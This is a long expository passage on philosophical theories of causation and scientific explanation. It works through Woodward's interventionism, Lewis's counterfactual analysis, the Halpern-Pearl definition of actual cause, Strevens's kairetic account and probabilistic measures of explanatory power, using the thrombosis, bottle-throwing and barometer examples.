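The barometer is statistically relevant to the storm without influencing it. In 1976 Germund Hesslow described a case in which a cause can be statistically irrelevant to its effect. Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis, the formation of a clot in a blood vessel, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can itself cause thrombosis.

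Suppose that taking the pill adds 0.2 to the probability of thrombosis directly, that it lowers the probability of pregnancy by 0.5, and that pregnancy adds 0.4 to the probability of thrombosis. (These figures are invented, and real risks are far lower.) The influence that runs through pregnancy is the product of its two steps, so the total effect of the pill is

0.2 + (−0.5 × 0.4) = 0

To see what this means for the statistics, suppose also that 60 per cent of women who don't take the pill become pregnant, and that a woman who neither takes it nor becomes pregnant has a 0.1 probability of thrombosis. The other probabilities follow:

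| Probability of thrombosis | Pregnant | Not pregnant |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the pill | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Does not take the pill | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Only 10 per cent of the women on the pill become pregnant. Averaging over both columns gives

P(thrombosis | pill) = 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.34

P(thrombosis | no pill) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34

If a coin flip decides who takes the pill, so that nothing confounds the comparison, the pill is statistically irrelevant to thrombosis in this population. Intervening on the pill alone doesn't change the probability of thrombosis either. Yet a woman who took the pill, did not become pregnant and developed a clot can reasonably blame the pill, because her risk was 0.3 and would have been 0.1 if she had not taken it and still not become pregnant.

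Woodward deals with this by distinguishing two kinds of cause. X is a *total cause* of Y if some intervention on X alone would change Y or its probability. X is a *direct cause* of Y, relative to a set of variables, if some intervention on X would change Y while independent interventions hold all the other variables in the set fixed. In this population the pill is a direct cause of thrombosis but not a total cause. It is a direct cause because if we fix whether a woman becomes pregnant and then change whether she takes the pill, the probability of thrombosis changes by 0.2. Woodward also defines a contributing cause, which influences Y along some route that may pass through other variables, as the pill does through pregnancy.

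Which kind of cause matters depends on the question. A health minister who wonders whether free contraceptives would lead to more thrombosis needs the total effect, while a doctor explaining a clot in a patient who never became pregnant needs the direct effect. The total effect can also differ between groups. For women who take the pill for acne and have no chance of becoming pregnant, it raises the probability of thrombosis from 0.1 to 0.3. Hitchcock (2003) uses the pills as one of several examples in *Of Humean Bondage* and concludes that philosophers should stop looking for a single relation called "the causal relation" and describe the many ways events can be connected.

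### Is the definition circular?

All four conditions use causal language, so Woodward cannot define causation in non-causal terms, and he doesn't claim to. He denies that this makes his account viciously circular. To test whether a drug causes recovery, we need to know how the coin flip is connected to the drug and to the other causes of recovery. If we also had to know whether the drug causes recovery, we could not learn that from the experiment.

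This is a good reply for experimenters, who always start with some causal knowledge. But someone with no causal beliefs could not use the definition, because they could never establish that anything was an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Causation and Manipulability* describes a proposal by Luke Glynn that tries to avoid this circularity. It keeps causal models but evaluates the counterfactuals by the philosopher David Lewis's rules, which imagine a small miracle bringing about the change in the cause.

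Woodward's theory is also not trivial, since its implications differ from those of other theories of causation. Suppose a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies. No energy or momentum passes from the gardener to the plant, so the omission is not a cause of the death on theories like Salmon's, which require a connecting process. On Woodward's theory it is a cause, because watering the plant would have saved it.

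Rival theories face much the same circularity. Cartwright and Eells also had to assume causal knowledge to choose which factors to hold fixed. *Metaphysics of Causation* surveys six families of theories, including probabilistic and counterfactual ones, and finds that none provides a complete reduction of causation. In *Interventionism Defended*, Woodward adds that researchers in several disciplines find interventionist definitions illuminating despite the circularity, and suggests that philosophers should ask how that is possible.

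### Moving the moon and changing someone's race

The moon's gravity causes the tides, although nobody can move the moon. Woodward's definition allows for this, because it concerns what *would* happen if the moon were moved. But it may be physically impossible for anything to move the moon in a way that meets his conditions for an intervention. Moving it might take another massive body, which would also pull on the oceans directly and so violate the second condition.

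Woodward replies that an intervention is possible in the relevant sense if well-founded theory lets us describe it coherently and work out its consequences. Newton's theory lets us do both for an intervention on the moon. Physicists reason the same way about a force concentrated in a single instant. No real force acts like that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* remarks, but the mathematics and predictions are well defined.

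Woodward acknowledges that this notion of possibility is not perfectly clear. Marcellesi considers it the theory's fatal weakness and sees no easy repair. If we drop the possibility requirement and, like Pearl, set variables to any value, we could write an equation linking an animal's species to its blood temperature, change the species from "lizard" to "kitten", and conclude that being a kitten causes warm-bloodedness. Some people are happy with that conclusion. Others reply that nobody knows what it would be to turn a particular lizard into a kitten, and would rather cite the genes and biochemical pathways that regulate body temperature, which biologists can change.

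The dispute has practical consequences for causal claims about race. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland argued that race is not a cause because nobody can manipulate it. Woodward (2026), in *Race as a Cause*, argues more mildly that when nobody can manipulate a property, causal claims about it are often unclear and need rewording. For example, the claim that a man would have earned more had he been of another race is unclear because we don't know whether to imagine him with different parents, in a different neighbourhood, or merely with a different appearance. Woodward recommends studying the specific economic and social mechanisms that produce racial disadvantage.

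*Is Race a Cause?* (Marcellesi, 2013) argues that we cannot explain racial discrimination without treating race as a cause. Woodward thinks other variables give a better explanation here too. A well-known experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan suggests one such variable. They sent employers fictitious CVs, some with names common among Black Americans and some with names common among white Americans, and the white-sounding names drew more replies. The experimenters changed the name, and with it what the employer was likely to believe about the applicant's race, without changing anyone's race. The employer's belief is a variable people can intervene on, and it explains why the other CVs drew fewer replies. A critic can still point out that outside the experiment, the applicant's actual race is usually what gives the employer that belief.

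### Dependence on the choice of variables

Some interventions are possible but ambiguous. Medical researchers once studied the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, low-density (LDL), which makes heart disease more likely, and high-density (HDL), which makes it less likely. Raising a patient's total cholesterol by 20 points has no definite effect on the risk of heart disease, because the effect depends on which kind rises. Treating LDL and HDL as separate variables removes the ambiguity. Woodward considers it a merit of his approach that it bears on which variables we should use in causal claims.

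The choice of variables also affects which causes count as direct. If the model contains a clotting factor through which the pill produces thrombosis, the pill is no longer a direct cause. If we leave out pregnancy and consider only the pill and thrombosis, no intervention on the pill makes any difference, and the pill doesn't appear to be a cause at all. Strevens has criticised Woodward for making causation relative to a choice of variables. Woodward answers that X contributes to Y, without qualification, if it does so relative to at least one suitable set of variables.

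That protects the claim that the pill contributes to thrombosis, which now holds whichever model we use. Claims of irrelevance are harder to establish. A trial in which a drug has no total effect does not prove that the drug is irrelevant to the outcome, because adding an omitted variable might reveal two routes whose effects cancel. Another question is how detailed the variables should be, on which Franklin-Hall (2016) challenges Woodward in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*.

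### What makes the counterfactuals true

If someone had doubled the charge density of the wire, the field would have doubled. Many philosophers hold that something else about the world, such as a law of nature or a power in the objects, must make a counterfactual like this true. Some add that once we have found what makes it true, we can define causation in terms of that, without referring to interventions.

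Woodward distinguishes two demands. The first is for an ordinary scientific explanation of why a counterfactual holds. Coulomb's law provides one for the wire, and biochemistry should provide one for a drug that would help patients if they took it. The second is for a truth-maker that can be described without counterfactuals or any notion of possibility or necessity. Woodward regards this second demand as a metaphysical doctrine that needs its own argument, and he defends his refusal to supply such truth-makers in the dialogue *Interventionism and the Missing Metaphysics* (Woodward, 2014). We can know that the wire's charge matters and its colour doesn't without settling this issue, but someone who wants to know what causation is may reasonably think that Woodward stops too early.

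Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, tries to go further by basing causal inference on systems of laws in which each variable depends on others before it and on influences from outside the system that are statistically independent of one another. On a view like this, causal claims rest partly on facts about probability, which is closer to what the probabilists wanted.

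### What a probabilist can answer

In the thrombosis case, a probabilist can point out that the pill is irrelevant only in the population as a whole, since within each column of the table it raises the probability of thrombosis by 0.2. The four combinations of pill use and pregnancy all have different probabilities, so Salmon's model gives each its own cell and includes the pill in the explanation. Cartwright's and Eells's rule instead counts the pill as neutral, because the pill affects whether a woman becomes pregnant and we therefore may not hold pregnancy fixed. Probabilists therefore need the distinction between total and direct causes as much as Woodward does.

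The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Minimality condition, which requires a direct cause to change the probability of its effect, given the effect's other direct causes. This is one of the two general conditions in Pearl's proof about recovering a causal graph from probabilities. If we know that the pill comes before pregnancy, that pregnancy comes before thrombosis, and that there are no unrecorded common causes, we can infer from the frequencies that an arrow runs from the pill to thrombosis.

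The inference can go badly wrong if we don't know the order of events. Many algorithms for finding causal structure assume a stronger condition, Faithfulness, which rules out exact cancellation. Given the thrombosis data, such an algorithm would find that the pill and thrombosis are independent, and that each is correlated with pregnancy. Two separate causes of a common effect produce this pattern, so the algorithm would conclude that thrombosis causes pregnancy. Defenders of Faithfulness reply that exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence. If the direct effect were 0.21 instead of 0.20, the pill would have a total effect of 0.01, and enough data would reveal it. Cartwright and Holly Andersen argue that violations of Faithfulness are widespread. A thermostat, for example, is designed to produce something close to a violation. Cold weather cools a house but also makes the furnace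 run harder, so the indoor temperature hardly changes.

Unrecorded common causes are a bigger problem. Suppose that neither the pill nor pregnancy affects clotting, but 34 per cent of women have an unrecorded trait that always causes thrombosis and makes pregnancy more likely. Among women who don't take the pill, 88 per cent of those with the trait become pregnant, and 45 per cent of those without it. Among women on the pill, the figures are 21 and 4.5 per cent. These figures reproduce every entry in the table, up to rounding. Pregnant women on the pill still have thrombosis more often than other pregnant women, because a woman who became pregnant despite the pill probably has the trait.

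Assigning the pill by coin flip would not distinguish this world from the original one, since the frequencies would be the same in both. Researchers would also have to hold pregnancy fixed, for instance by randomly giving either the pill or a placebo to women who have been sterilised. If the pill causes thrombosis directly, the rate of thrombosis will be 20 percentage points higher among the women on the pill. If the hidden trait is responsible, the rate will be the same in both groups.

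A probabilist can reply that the result of this experiment is itself a pair of frequencies. Nobody observes what would have happened to a patient under the other treatment. Researchers who draw a causal conclusion from a randomised trial assume that if the treatment had no effect, randomising it would make it statistically independent of recovery. That assumption is a special case of the Markov condition, a general principle linking causes to probabilities. It says that, given its direct causes, a variable is statistically independent of everything except its own effects.

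Often researchers don't need an experiment at all. If they have recorded a set of background factors that accounts for all the confounding, and each treatment occurs in every background, they can calculate the effect of an intervention from observed frequencies:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = the sum, over every background b, of P(Y | X = x, b) × P(b)

This is the weighted average that Dupré recommended. If stone size is the only confounder in the kidney-stone data, then the averages of 0.83 for treatment A and 0.78 for treatment B are the success rates we should expect if everyone received that treatment. Both the probabilist and the interventionist still need causal knowledge to choose the background factors.

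Cartwright objects that interventionism takes one way of testing causal claims and treats it as part of their meaning. Woodward agrees that observational data can confirm a causal claim, but holds that the claim is about what would happen in an experiment nobody has performed. His view explains why some statistical methods work better than others. Suppose a lottery decides who is offered a drug, and winning affects health only by changing who takes it. Even if some winners refuse the drug, researchers can use the lottery to estimate the drug's effect on those who take it because they won. They call the lottery an instrumental variable, and it works because it is close to being an intervention.

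## Counterfactual dependence and the causes of a single event

Even when a drug is given out by lottery, the results can't show whether it cured one particular winner, who might have recovered anyway. People often want to know the actual causes of a single outcome like this recovery, meaning the events that produced it, rather than the types of event that tend to produce such outcomes.

Lawyers look for actual causes with the "but-for" test, on which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. The philosopher David Hume had the same idea in the eighteenth century, when he wrote that without the cause "the second never had existed". Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, developed it into an analysis with three steps:

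1. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true if some possible world with both A and C is more like ours than any world with A but without C. A possible world is a complete way things might have gone.
2. An event E depends causally on a distinct event C if both occurred and E would not have occurred without C.
3. C is a cause of E if a chain of events leads from C to E, each depending causally on the one before.

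For Lewis, a long stretch of history that exactly matches ours counts heavily towards a world's similarity to ours, and can outweigh a small miracle, meaning a minor violation of our laws of nature. The closest world in which the barometer's needle stays up is therefore one where the pressure still drops but the instrument sticks, and the storm still comes. This also rules out backtracking, which here would mean concluding that if the needle had stayed up, the pressure would have too. Lewis admits that similarity between worlds is vague, and that this makes causation vague too.

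### The causal history of a car crash

Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, builds a theory of explanation on this. His thesis is that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history". In his example, a car crash depends on an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner. Each of these has its own causes, which have causes in turn, perhaps without end, so the crash's causal history includes the birth of the driver's grandmother as well as the ice.

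Lewis would reply to Salmon's example of the delinquent boy that the boy's birth is part of the causal history, but hardly anyone asking about the delinquency wants to be told about it. People who argue over whether the tyre or the drink was "the" cause of a crash disagree only about which part of the history matters for their purposes. This answer relies mostly on the questioner's interests to select the relevant causes, whereas a criterion of relevance was supposed to help select them.

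Contrastive questions rule out more causes. Asked why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford or Uppsala, Lewis answers that Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends and plenty of trains would be a wrong answer, because it would also have been in the causal history of a visit to Oxford. Asking why the boy became delinquent rather than law-abiding rules out his birth for the same reason.

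Information about a causal history can also be negative. Suppose that a collapsing star stops, not because any pressure holds it up, but because any denser state would violate the Pauli exclusion principle, a law of quantum mechanics. Lewis replies that we still learn something about the causes of the stopping, namely that it had none except those of the collapse itself. This saves his thesis, but the same information would be true wherever the collapse had ended, and only the exclusion principle explains why it ended where it did.

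### Two rocks and one bottle

Suzy and Billy are both about to throw rocks at a bottle, and neither ever misses. Suzy throws, so Billy puts his rock down, and her rock breaks the bottle. The breakage doesn't depend on her throw, because if she hadn't thrown, Billy would have. But the breakage does depend on her rock being in mid-air a moment later, when Billy has already given up, and the rock being in mid-air depends on her throw. This chain of dependence makes her throw a cause of the breakage.

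In the second version, both of them throw, and Suzy's rock arrives first. The chain of dependence now breaks, because if her rock had vanished at any moment of its flight, Billy's would have smashed the bottle an instant later. On the 1973 analysis, Suzy's throw therefore did not cause the breakage. Philosophers call such cases pre-emption, since one cause prevents another that would have produced the same effect.

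Treating a breakage an instant later as a different breakage would make the actual one depend on Suzy, but it would also count too many things as causes. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, discuss a forest that would have burned in May if heavy rain had not fallen in April, and that burned in June instead. If a later fire is a different fire, the rain caused the fire, which sounds absurd. They say the rain was a cause of there being a fire in June as opposed to May, but not of there being a fire.

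### Holding the facts fixed

A better response is to ask what would have happened without Suzy's throw if certain other facts had stayed as they were. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, does this with causal models in which every variable follows from its direct causes by an equation. One or more variables with their actual values, written X = x, are an actual cause of an outcome if they meet three conditions:

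- **AC1.** X = x and the outcome both actually occurred.
- **AC2.** There is some other value x′ for X, and some set W of other variables (possibly empty), such that if we set X to x′ and hold W at its *actual* values, the outcome does not occur.
- **AC3.** X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

When W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. AC3 excludes unnecessary parts from a cause. Without AC3, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

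For the bottle we need five variables, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. ST and BT record whether Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH whether their rocks hit the intact bottle, and BS whether it shatters. The equations are:

SH = ST

BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0, otherwise 0

BS = 1 if SH = 1 or BH = 1, otherwise 0

| | What happened | Suzy doesn't throw | Suzy doesn't throw, BH held at 0 | Billy doesn't throw |
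|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| BT | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SH | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| BH | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| BS | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second column of numbers shows the but-for test, which Suzy's throw fails. In the third column, we hold BH at 0 because Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. The bottle then survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw is an actual cause. Billy's throw is not an actual cause, because without it Suzy's rock still hits, whichever variables we hold at their actual values. The two throws together meet AC1 and AC2 but fail AC3, because Suzy's throw is enough on its own.

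Halpern defends imagining a world in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's perfectly aimed rock misses anyway. This may seem odd, but he says we argue this way when we blame Suzy, by pointing out that her rock hit the bottle and Billy's didn't. Two earlier versions of the definition also allowed variables to be set to values they never had, for instance by stopping Billy from throwing. They needed a further condition to prevent Billy's throw from counting as a cause too.

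The verdict depends on the choice of variables. If we leave out SH and BH, the only equation is that the bottle shatters if either of them throws, and nothing in the model distinguishes Suzy from Billy. The modeler must already know that it matters which rock hit, so this method, like Woodward's interventions, requires prior causal knowledge to reach causal conclusions.

Contraceptive pills and thrombosis can fit the same pattern. A woman's clot may come directly from the pill when, without the pill, she would have become pregnant and had a clot from the pregnancy. The clot then doesn't depend on the pill, but it does depend on the pill if we hold fixed that she was not pregnant, so the pill is an actual cause.

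### A fire with two sufficient causes

Lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match there. Either alone would have burned the forest down, and neither stopped the other from taking effect. This is called overdetermination, and it also occurs when either of two entries on a loan form would have been enough for a refusal.

Neither the lightning nor the match meets AC2 alone, because the forest still burns if one is removed and the other is held at its actual value. The two meet it together, so on the modified definition the pair is the actual cause and each is only part of a cause. If the fire had needed both, each would have been a cause by itself. Halpern considers it an advantage that the definition distinguishes these two situations, and suggests that what we ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes. Similarly, if a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2, no single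 vote is a cause of the victory, but any eight of the seventeen together are, because the candidate would have lost 9 to 10 if those eight had gone to the other side.

Suppose that a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin never adds the poison. The person survives if there is an antidote or no poison, just as the forest burns if there is lightning or a match. In each case both conditions hold, so the antidote is part of a cause of the survival just as the lightning is part of a cause of the fire. Yet most people would say that the lightning helped to cause the fire but the antidote did not help to cause the survival.

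Structural equations can't distinguish between cases that share the same equation, such as a person surviving after taking an antidote when there was no poison, and a fire that either lightning or arson could start. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concludes that causation involves more than structural equations, and adds information about what is normal. To show that the antidote mattered, we have to imagine a poisoning. Under reasonable assumptions, that world is not at least as normal as the actual one, so we may disregard it. We can't disregard a world with neither lightning nor arson for this reason, because it is perfectly normal.

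The addition gives the intuitive answers, but it makes what caused an outcome depend partly on what we regard as normal. The definition also relies on it heavily. If the assassin adds poison only because he has seen the bodyguard add the antidote, the antidote counts as a cause of the survival under all three versions of the definition. It also counts as a cause under Lewis's analysis, because by the time the victim drinks, his survival depends on the antidote being in the cup. Halpern again appeals to normality to avoid this result.

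### Explaining something to someone

In looking for actual causes, we take all the facts as given. Someone who asks for an explanation lacks some of them. Halpern and Pearl therefore define explanation relative to K, the set of situations that the questioner considers possible. In the simplest case she knows the equations but not all the facts. X = x explains an outcome, relative to K, if:

1. the outcome occurs in every situation in K;
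2. in every situation in K where X = x is true, it is a sufficient cause of the outcome, meaning that it contains an actual cause, perhaps with idle additions;
3. no smaller part of X = x meets condition 2;
4. X = x is true in some situations in K and false in others.

The second condition is causal and rules out explaining a flagpole's height by its shadow. The first and fourth are epistemic. The first requires that the questioner already accept that the outcome occurred, and the fourth requires that the explanation be new to her and consistent with what she knows.

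Mr Johansson has lung cancer after working for years in asbestos manufacturing. His job explains the illness to someone who knows that asbestos causes cancer but not where he worked. If the person knows about his job but not that asbestos causes cancer, the explanation is instead the part of the causal model that links asbestos to cancer, which a more general version of the definition allows. Nothing could explain the illness to someone who already knows everything relevant.

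What the questioner considers possible also affects how much an explanation must include. Suppose a forest burns only if two arsonists both drop matches, or if lightning strikes. "The first arsonist dropped a match" doesn't explain the fire to someone who thinks he may have acted alone while lightning caused the fire. That person needs to be told that both arsonists dropped matches. If one match were enough, naming either arsonist would explain the fire.

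Explanations can be partial. Suppose Victoria is tanned and has been to the Canary Islands. The trip doesn't fully explain her tan to someone who thinks she may have had cloudy weather there and gone to a tanning salon. If the probability that it was sunny, given that she went and is tanned, is 0.9, Halpern and Pearl call the trip a partial explanation with a goodness of 0.9.

Lewis also considers what people already know, but he applies it to the act of explaining. If an explanation tells the listener nothing new, the act is unsatisfactory, but the information is still explanatory. Borner (2023), in *Causal Explanations*, gives a reason to separate these two judgments. Suppose a ranger explains a fire by saying that lightning struck and the forest was dry. A listener who already knew that the forest was dry has still received a good explanation. If the ranger says that lightning struck and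 the owls had slept badly, the listener is baffled. An explanation can still be good if it includes redundant information but not, as Salmon said, if it includes irrelevant information.

Yet the definition can admit irrelevant information into an explanation. In Borner's example, Suzy misses whenever she is drunk, and the questioner knows that Billy is sober but not whether Suzy is, or who threw. "Billy threw" doesn't qualify as an explanation of the broken bottle, because Suzy's rock may have got there first. "Suzy threw" doesn't qualify either, because she may have been drunk. But "Suzy and Billy both threw" does, because one of the two throws must then have broken the bottle. The other throw was irrelevant, but the questioner can't tell which one it was.

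To fix this, Borner requires a stronger kind of cause, one that would have produced the outcome whatever else had varied, apart from the steps between cause and outcome. A potential explanation must be something that, for all the questioner knows, was such a cause, though it may leave out parts of the cause she already knows. "Billy threw" then qualifies, as does "Suzy threw and was sober", but the combination of both throws doesn't.

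### A lucky golf shot

Probability-raising theories also have trouble with single outcomes. In an example by Deborah Rosen, a golfer slices her drive far to the right, and the ball bounces off a tree and drops into the hole. Suppose a straight drive goes in once in 10,000 attempts and a sliced one once in a million. The slice caused the hole-in-one even though it made a hole-in-one less likely. If causes must raise the probabilities of their effects, the slice isn't a cause.

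Salmon's statistical-relevance model doesn't have this problem, because it counts factors that lower a probability as relevant. But it gives no reason to say that the ball went in because of the slice rather than despite it.

Hitchcock, in *Do All and Only Causes Raise the Probabilities of Effects?*, argues that both descriptions can be true, because we always compare a cause with some alternative. The slice raised the probability from zero compared with not swinging at all, but lowered it compared with a straight drive. Hitchcock's contrast is between causes, whereas Lewis's was between effects (Melbourne or Oxford).

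The reply is sound within its limits, but some will feel that the slice produced the hole-in-one whatever we compare it with, since the ball got there by way of the tree. We can express this as a chain in which a slice makes the ball much more likely than a straight drive does to hit the tree at that angle, and hitting the tree at that angle makes a hole-in-one much more likely. The slice also passes the but-for test, as long as a straight drive on that occasion would not have gone in.

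Hitchcock thinks the opposite kind of case is more troublesome. Two gunmen fire independently at a vase, each with a 50 per cent chance of hitting it, and only the first hits. The second shot raises the probability that the vase will break from 0.5 to 0.75, but it does not break the vase. Requiring a physical process between cause and effect doesn't help, because light and sound travel from the second gun to the vase. We would already need an account of relevance to say that these are the wrong sort of process.

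A defender of the probabilistic view can say that the causes of a chance event only contribute to its probability, and that no further causation is involved. Hitchcock compares two pairs of friends who share lottery winnings. Maria and Lucinda each buy a ticket, and Maria's wins, so her dollar bought the winning ticket. Desmond and James put their dollars together to buy two tickets in both names, and there is no fact about whose dollar bought the winning one. Two people pulling on a rope that might break seem to be like Desmond and James. The gunmen are like Maria and Lucinda, because one bullet hit and the other didn't.

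Hitchcock finds none of the replies to the vase case wholly persuasive. He adds that the case is a problem only for probabilistic theories of actual causes, since shooting at vases still tends to break them. The but-for test gives the right answer here, provided the second bullet would have missed anyway.

### Removing what a derivation doesn't need

Strevens starts from deduction, as Hempel did. His kairetic account has two stages. The first takes all the causal influences on an event from fundamental physics. Strevens leaves open which theory of causation best describes these influences. The second stage selects the ones that made a difference.

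According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the selection begins with premises that *causally entail* the event, meaning that they entail it logically and the deduction follows the direction of the causal influences. This excludes deducing a flagpole's height from its shadow, because that deduction runs from effect to cause. We then remove every premise the deduction doesn't need. For example, we remove the blue chalk on a pool player's cue ball because we can deduce where the eight ball went without mentioning the chalk. We weaken the remaining premises as far as the deduction allows, so "A 412-gram rock hit the window at 11.3 metres per second" might become "a hard object hit the window with at least a certain momentum". Whatever remains explains why the window broke.

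This approach handles pre-emption well because it removes Suzy's throw only from a deduction. The bottle would have broken even if she had not thrown, but removing her throw from the deduction that traces her rock to the bottle leaves premises that do not entail the breaking. A deduction from Billy's throw cannot replace this one, since it would need the false premise that the bottle was still intact when his rock arrived. In the overdetermined fire, one deduction starts from the lightning and another from the match, so each should count as explaining the fire.

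Weakening can go too far. A sonic boom can also break a window, so "a rock hit it or a sonic boom struck it" still entails the breakage. It is also weaker than "a rock hit it", so by the rule so far, we should prefer it. Strevens blocks this by requiring premises to be cohesive, meaning that the different ways of making a premise true must be neighbours in terms of fundamental physics. Impacts by slightly different rocks are neighbours in this sense, but a rock's impact and a sonic boom are not.

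But requiring cohesion threatens to rule out good explanations in other sciences. An economist explains a fall in sales by a rise in price, although buyers may pay in coins or by electronic transfer, which have little in common physically. Strevens answers that scientists often explain within a framework of things they take for granted. The economist can treat payment as a black box, and cohesion doesn't apply to what is inside it. Even so, someone could in principle improve the explanation by describing what is inside, and it is hard to see what the physics of coins would add. Woodward doesn't need the requirement, since he asks only whether sales would change if someone changed the price.

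The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that Strevens relies largely on intuition to decide when a deduction follows the causal influences. According to the encyclopedia, his account describes what must be physically true for scientists' explanations to work. Scientists don't arrive at those explanations by trimming a description in fundamental physics.

### Five factors compared

The table applies the criteria to five factors. The woman who takes the pill would otherwise have had a clot from pregnancy. Billy and Suzy both throw, and neither ever misses. The slice is compared with a straight drive, which would have missed the hole that day. Only the statistics are available for Hempel's model. When I apply the causal-process criterion, I ignore light and sound because they connect almost everything nearby.

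Hempel's model counts Billy's throw as explanatorily relevant because every bottle he throws at ends up broken, even if someone else breaks it. Salmon's statistical model puts bottles that either thrower throws at into a single cell, so it doesn't distinguish the two throws.

| Criterion | Barometer's fall, for the storm | Pills taken by a man, for his not becoming pregnant | Pill, for the clot | Billy's throw, for the broken bottle | Slice, for the hole-in-one |
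|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hempel: the outcome was to be expected | Yes, if it predicts storms reliably | Yes | No, too improbable | Yes | No, too improbable |
| Salmon: statistical relevance | No | No | Yes | Same as Suzy's | Yes |
| Cartwright and Eells: raises the probability in every background | No | No | No | No, but nor does Suzy's | No |
| Salmon: causal processes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
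| Woodward: interventions | No | No | Yes, as a direct cause | Yes, since it matters when Suzy doesn't throw | Yes |
| But-for test | No | No | No | No, but nor is Suzy's | Yes |
| Lewis: chains of dependence | No | No | Yes | No, but nor is Suzy's | Yes |
| Modified definition of an actual cause | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Strevens: kairetic account | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

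## How much a factor explains

The criteria compared so far determine only whether a factor is relevant. People also say that one cause explains an outcome better than another, which requires a measure of explanatory power, a number for how strongly a factor explains an outcome. The dispute over relevance also applies to these measures. They can measure how much a factor changes what we should expect, or how much the outcome would change if someone changed the factor.

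### Measuring the loss of surprise

Schupbach and Sprenger (2011), in *The Logic of Explanatory Power*, start from the idea that a powerful explanation makes its explanandum less surprising. A geologist accepts a prehistoric earthquake as the explanation of bent layers of bedrock to the extent that the bends would be less surprising if there had been an earthquake. Since people are surprised by what they thought improbable, a hypothesis h has positive power over e when P(e|h) is greater than P(e). Schupbach and Sprenger set out seven conditions on a measure of this power. Some concern its mathematical form, and the others include these:

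- Other things being equal, power increases with the statistical relevance between h and e.
- Power is zero exactly when h and e are statistically independent.
- Adding a claim to h that is independent of both h and e leaves the power unchanged.
- The power of h over e is the negative of its power over not-e.

They prove that only one formula satisfies all seven:

power = [P(h|e) − P(h|not e)] / [P(h|e) + P(h|not e)]

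It equals 1 when h guarantees e and −1 when h rules e out. In the storm model, the needle has fallen on 63.3 per cent of days with a storm and 14.2 per cent of days without one. For low pressure the figures are 66.7 and 5.3 per cent. The power of each over the storm is therefore

Needle: (0.633 − 0.142) / (0.633 + 0.142) ≈ 0.63

Low pressure: (0.667 − 0.053) / (0.667 + 0.053) ≈ 0.85

Schupbach and Sprenger's measure would give a barometer needle a high score for explaining a storm it does not help cause. They avoid this result by applying the measure only to hypotheses that would explain the outcome if true, and they rely on a theory of explanation to identify those hypotheses. Their measure therefore presupposes a criterion of explanatory relevance.

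Schupbach and Sprenger's formula improves on an older measure by the statistician I. J. Good, the logarithm of P(e|h) / P(e). Einstein explained Brownian motion, the jittering of particles suspended in a liquid, by the motion of atoms. Suppose we add an unrelated fact about the mating season of tree frogs to what he was explaining. That lowers both probabilities in Good's ratio by the same factor, so the explanatory power of Einstein's hypothesis stays the same by Good's measure. By Schupbach and Sprenger's formula, it falls. Similarly, if someone tosses a coin on the day of the storm, low pressure has an explanatory power of only 0.66 for "a storm came and the coin landed heads".

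### Measuring what a change in the cause would do

Sprenger (2017), in *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, measures how much difference a cause makes to its effect when we intervene on it:

strength = P(e|do(c)) − P(e|do(not c))

For the storm, this difference is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 for low pressure and again zero for the needle, so there is no need to exclude the needle beforehand.

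Sprenger argues for this formula partly on the grounds that strengths should multiply along a single chain of causes. For example, low pressure raises the probability that the needle falls by 0.8. If a fallen needle raises the probability that a harbour master hoists a warning flag by 0.5, then low pressure raises the probability of the flag by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Sprenger considers measures of strength that depend only on the two probabilities in the formula, never decreasing when the first increases and never increasing when the second does. Sprenger proves that every such measure that multiplies along chains ranks causes exactly as the formula does.

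Medical researchers call the same quantity the absolute risk reduction. They also report relative risk, which divides one probability by the other. Sprenger objects to relative risk for much the same reason as in the tree frog example. Suppose a painkiller relieves headaches but has no effect on cholesterol. Its ratio for "the headache goes and cholesterol falls" is as high as its ratio for "the headache goes", which might mislead a doctor into prescribing it for cholesterol.

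The difference measure is less suited to explaining single events. For example, an assassin poisons the king's wine, and a reliable second assassin will shoot the king if he doesn't drink it. The king drinks and dies. The measure gives the poison a strength of almost zero, because the king would almost certainly have died anyway. Using P(e|do(c)) alone would give the poison a strength of nearly 1, but it would also make an umbrella a strong cause of staying dry in a desert. Sprenger accepts the low score for the poison and leaves open whether the measure suits questions of responsibility.

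### Adding interventions to the measure of surprise

Eva and Stern (2017), in *Causal Explanatory Power*, keep Schupbach and Sprenger's formula but apply it to an intervention that brings the cause about. To calculate the result, it helps to rewrite the original formula using Bayes' theorem:

power = [P(e|h) − P(e)] / [P(e|h) + P(e) − 2 × P(e|h) × P(e)]

and then put P(e|do(c)) in place of P(e|h). For the needle, P(e|do(c)) and P(e) are both 0.24, so its power is zero. For low pressure we get

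(0.8 − 0.24) / (0.8 + 0.24 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.24) ≈ 0.85

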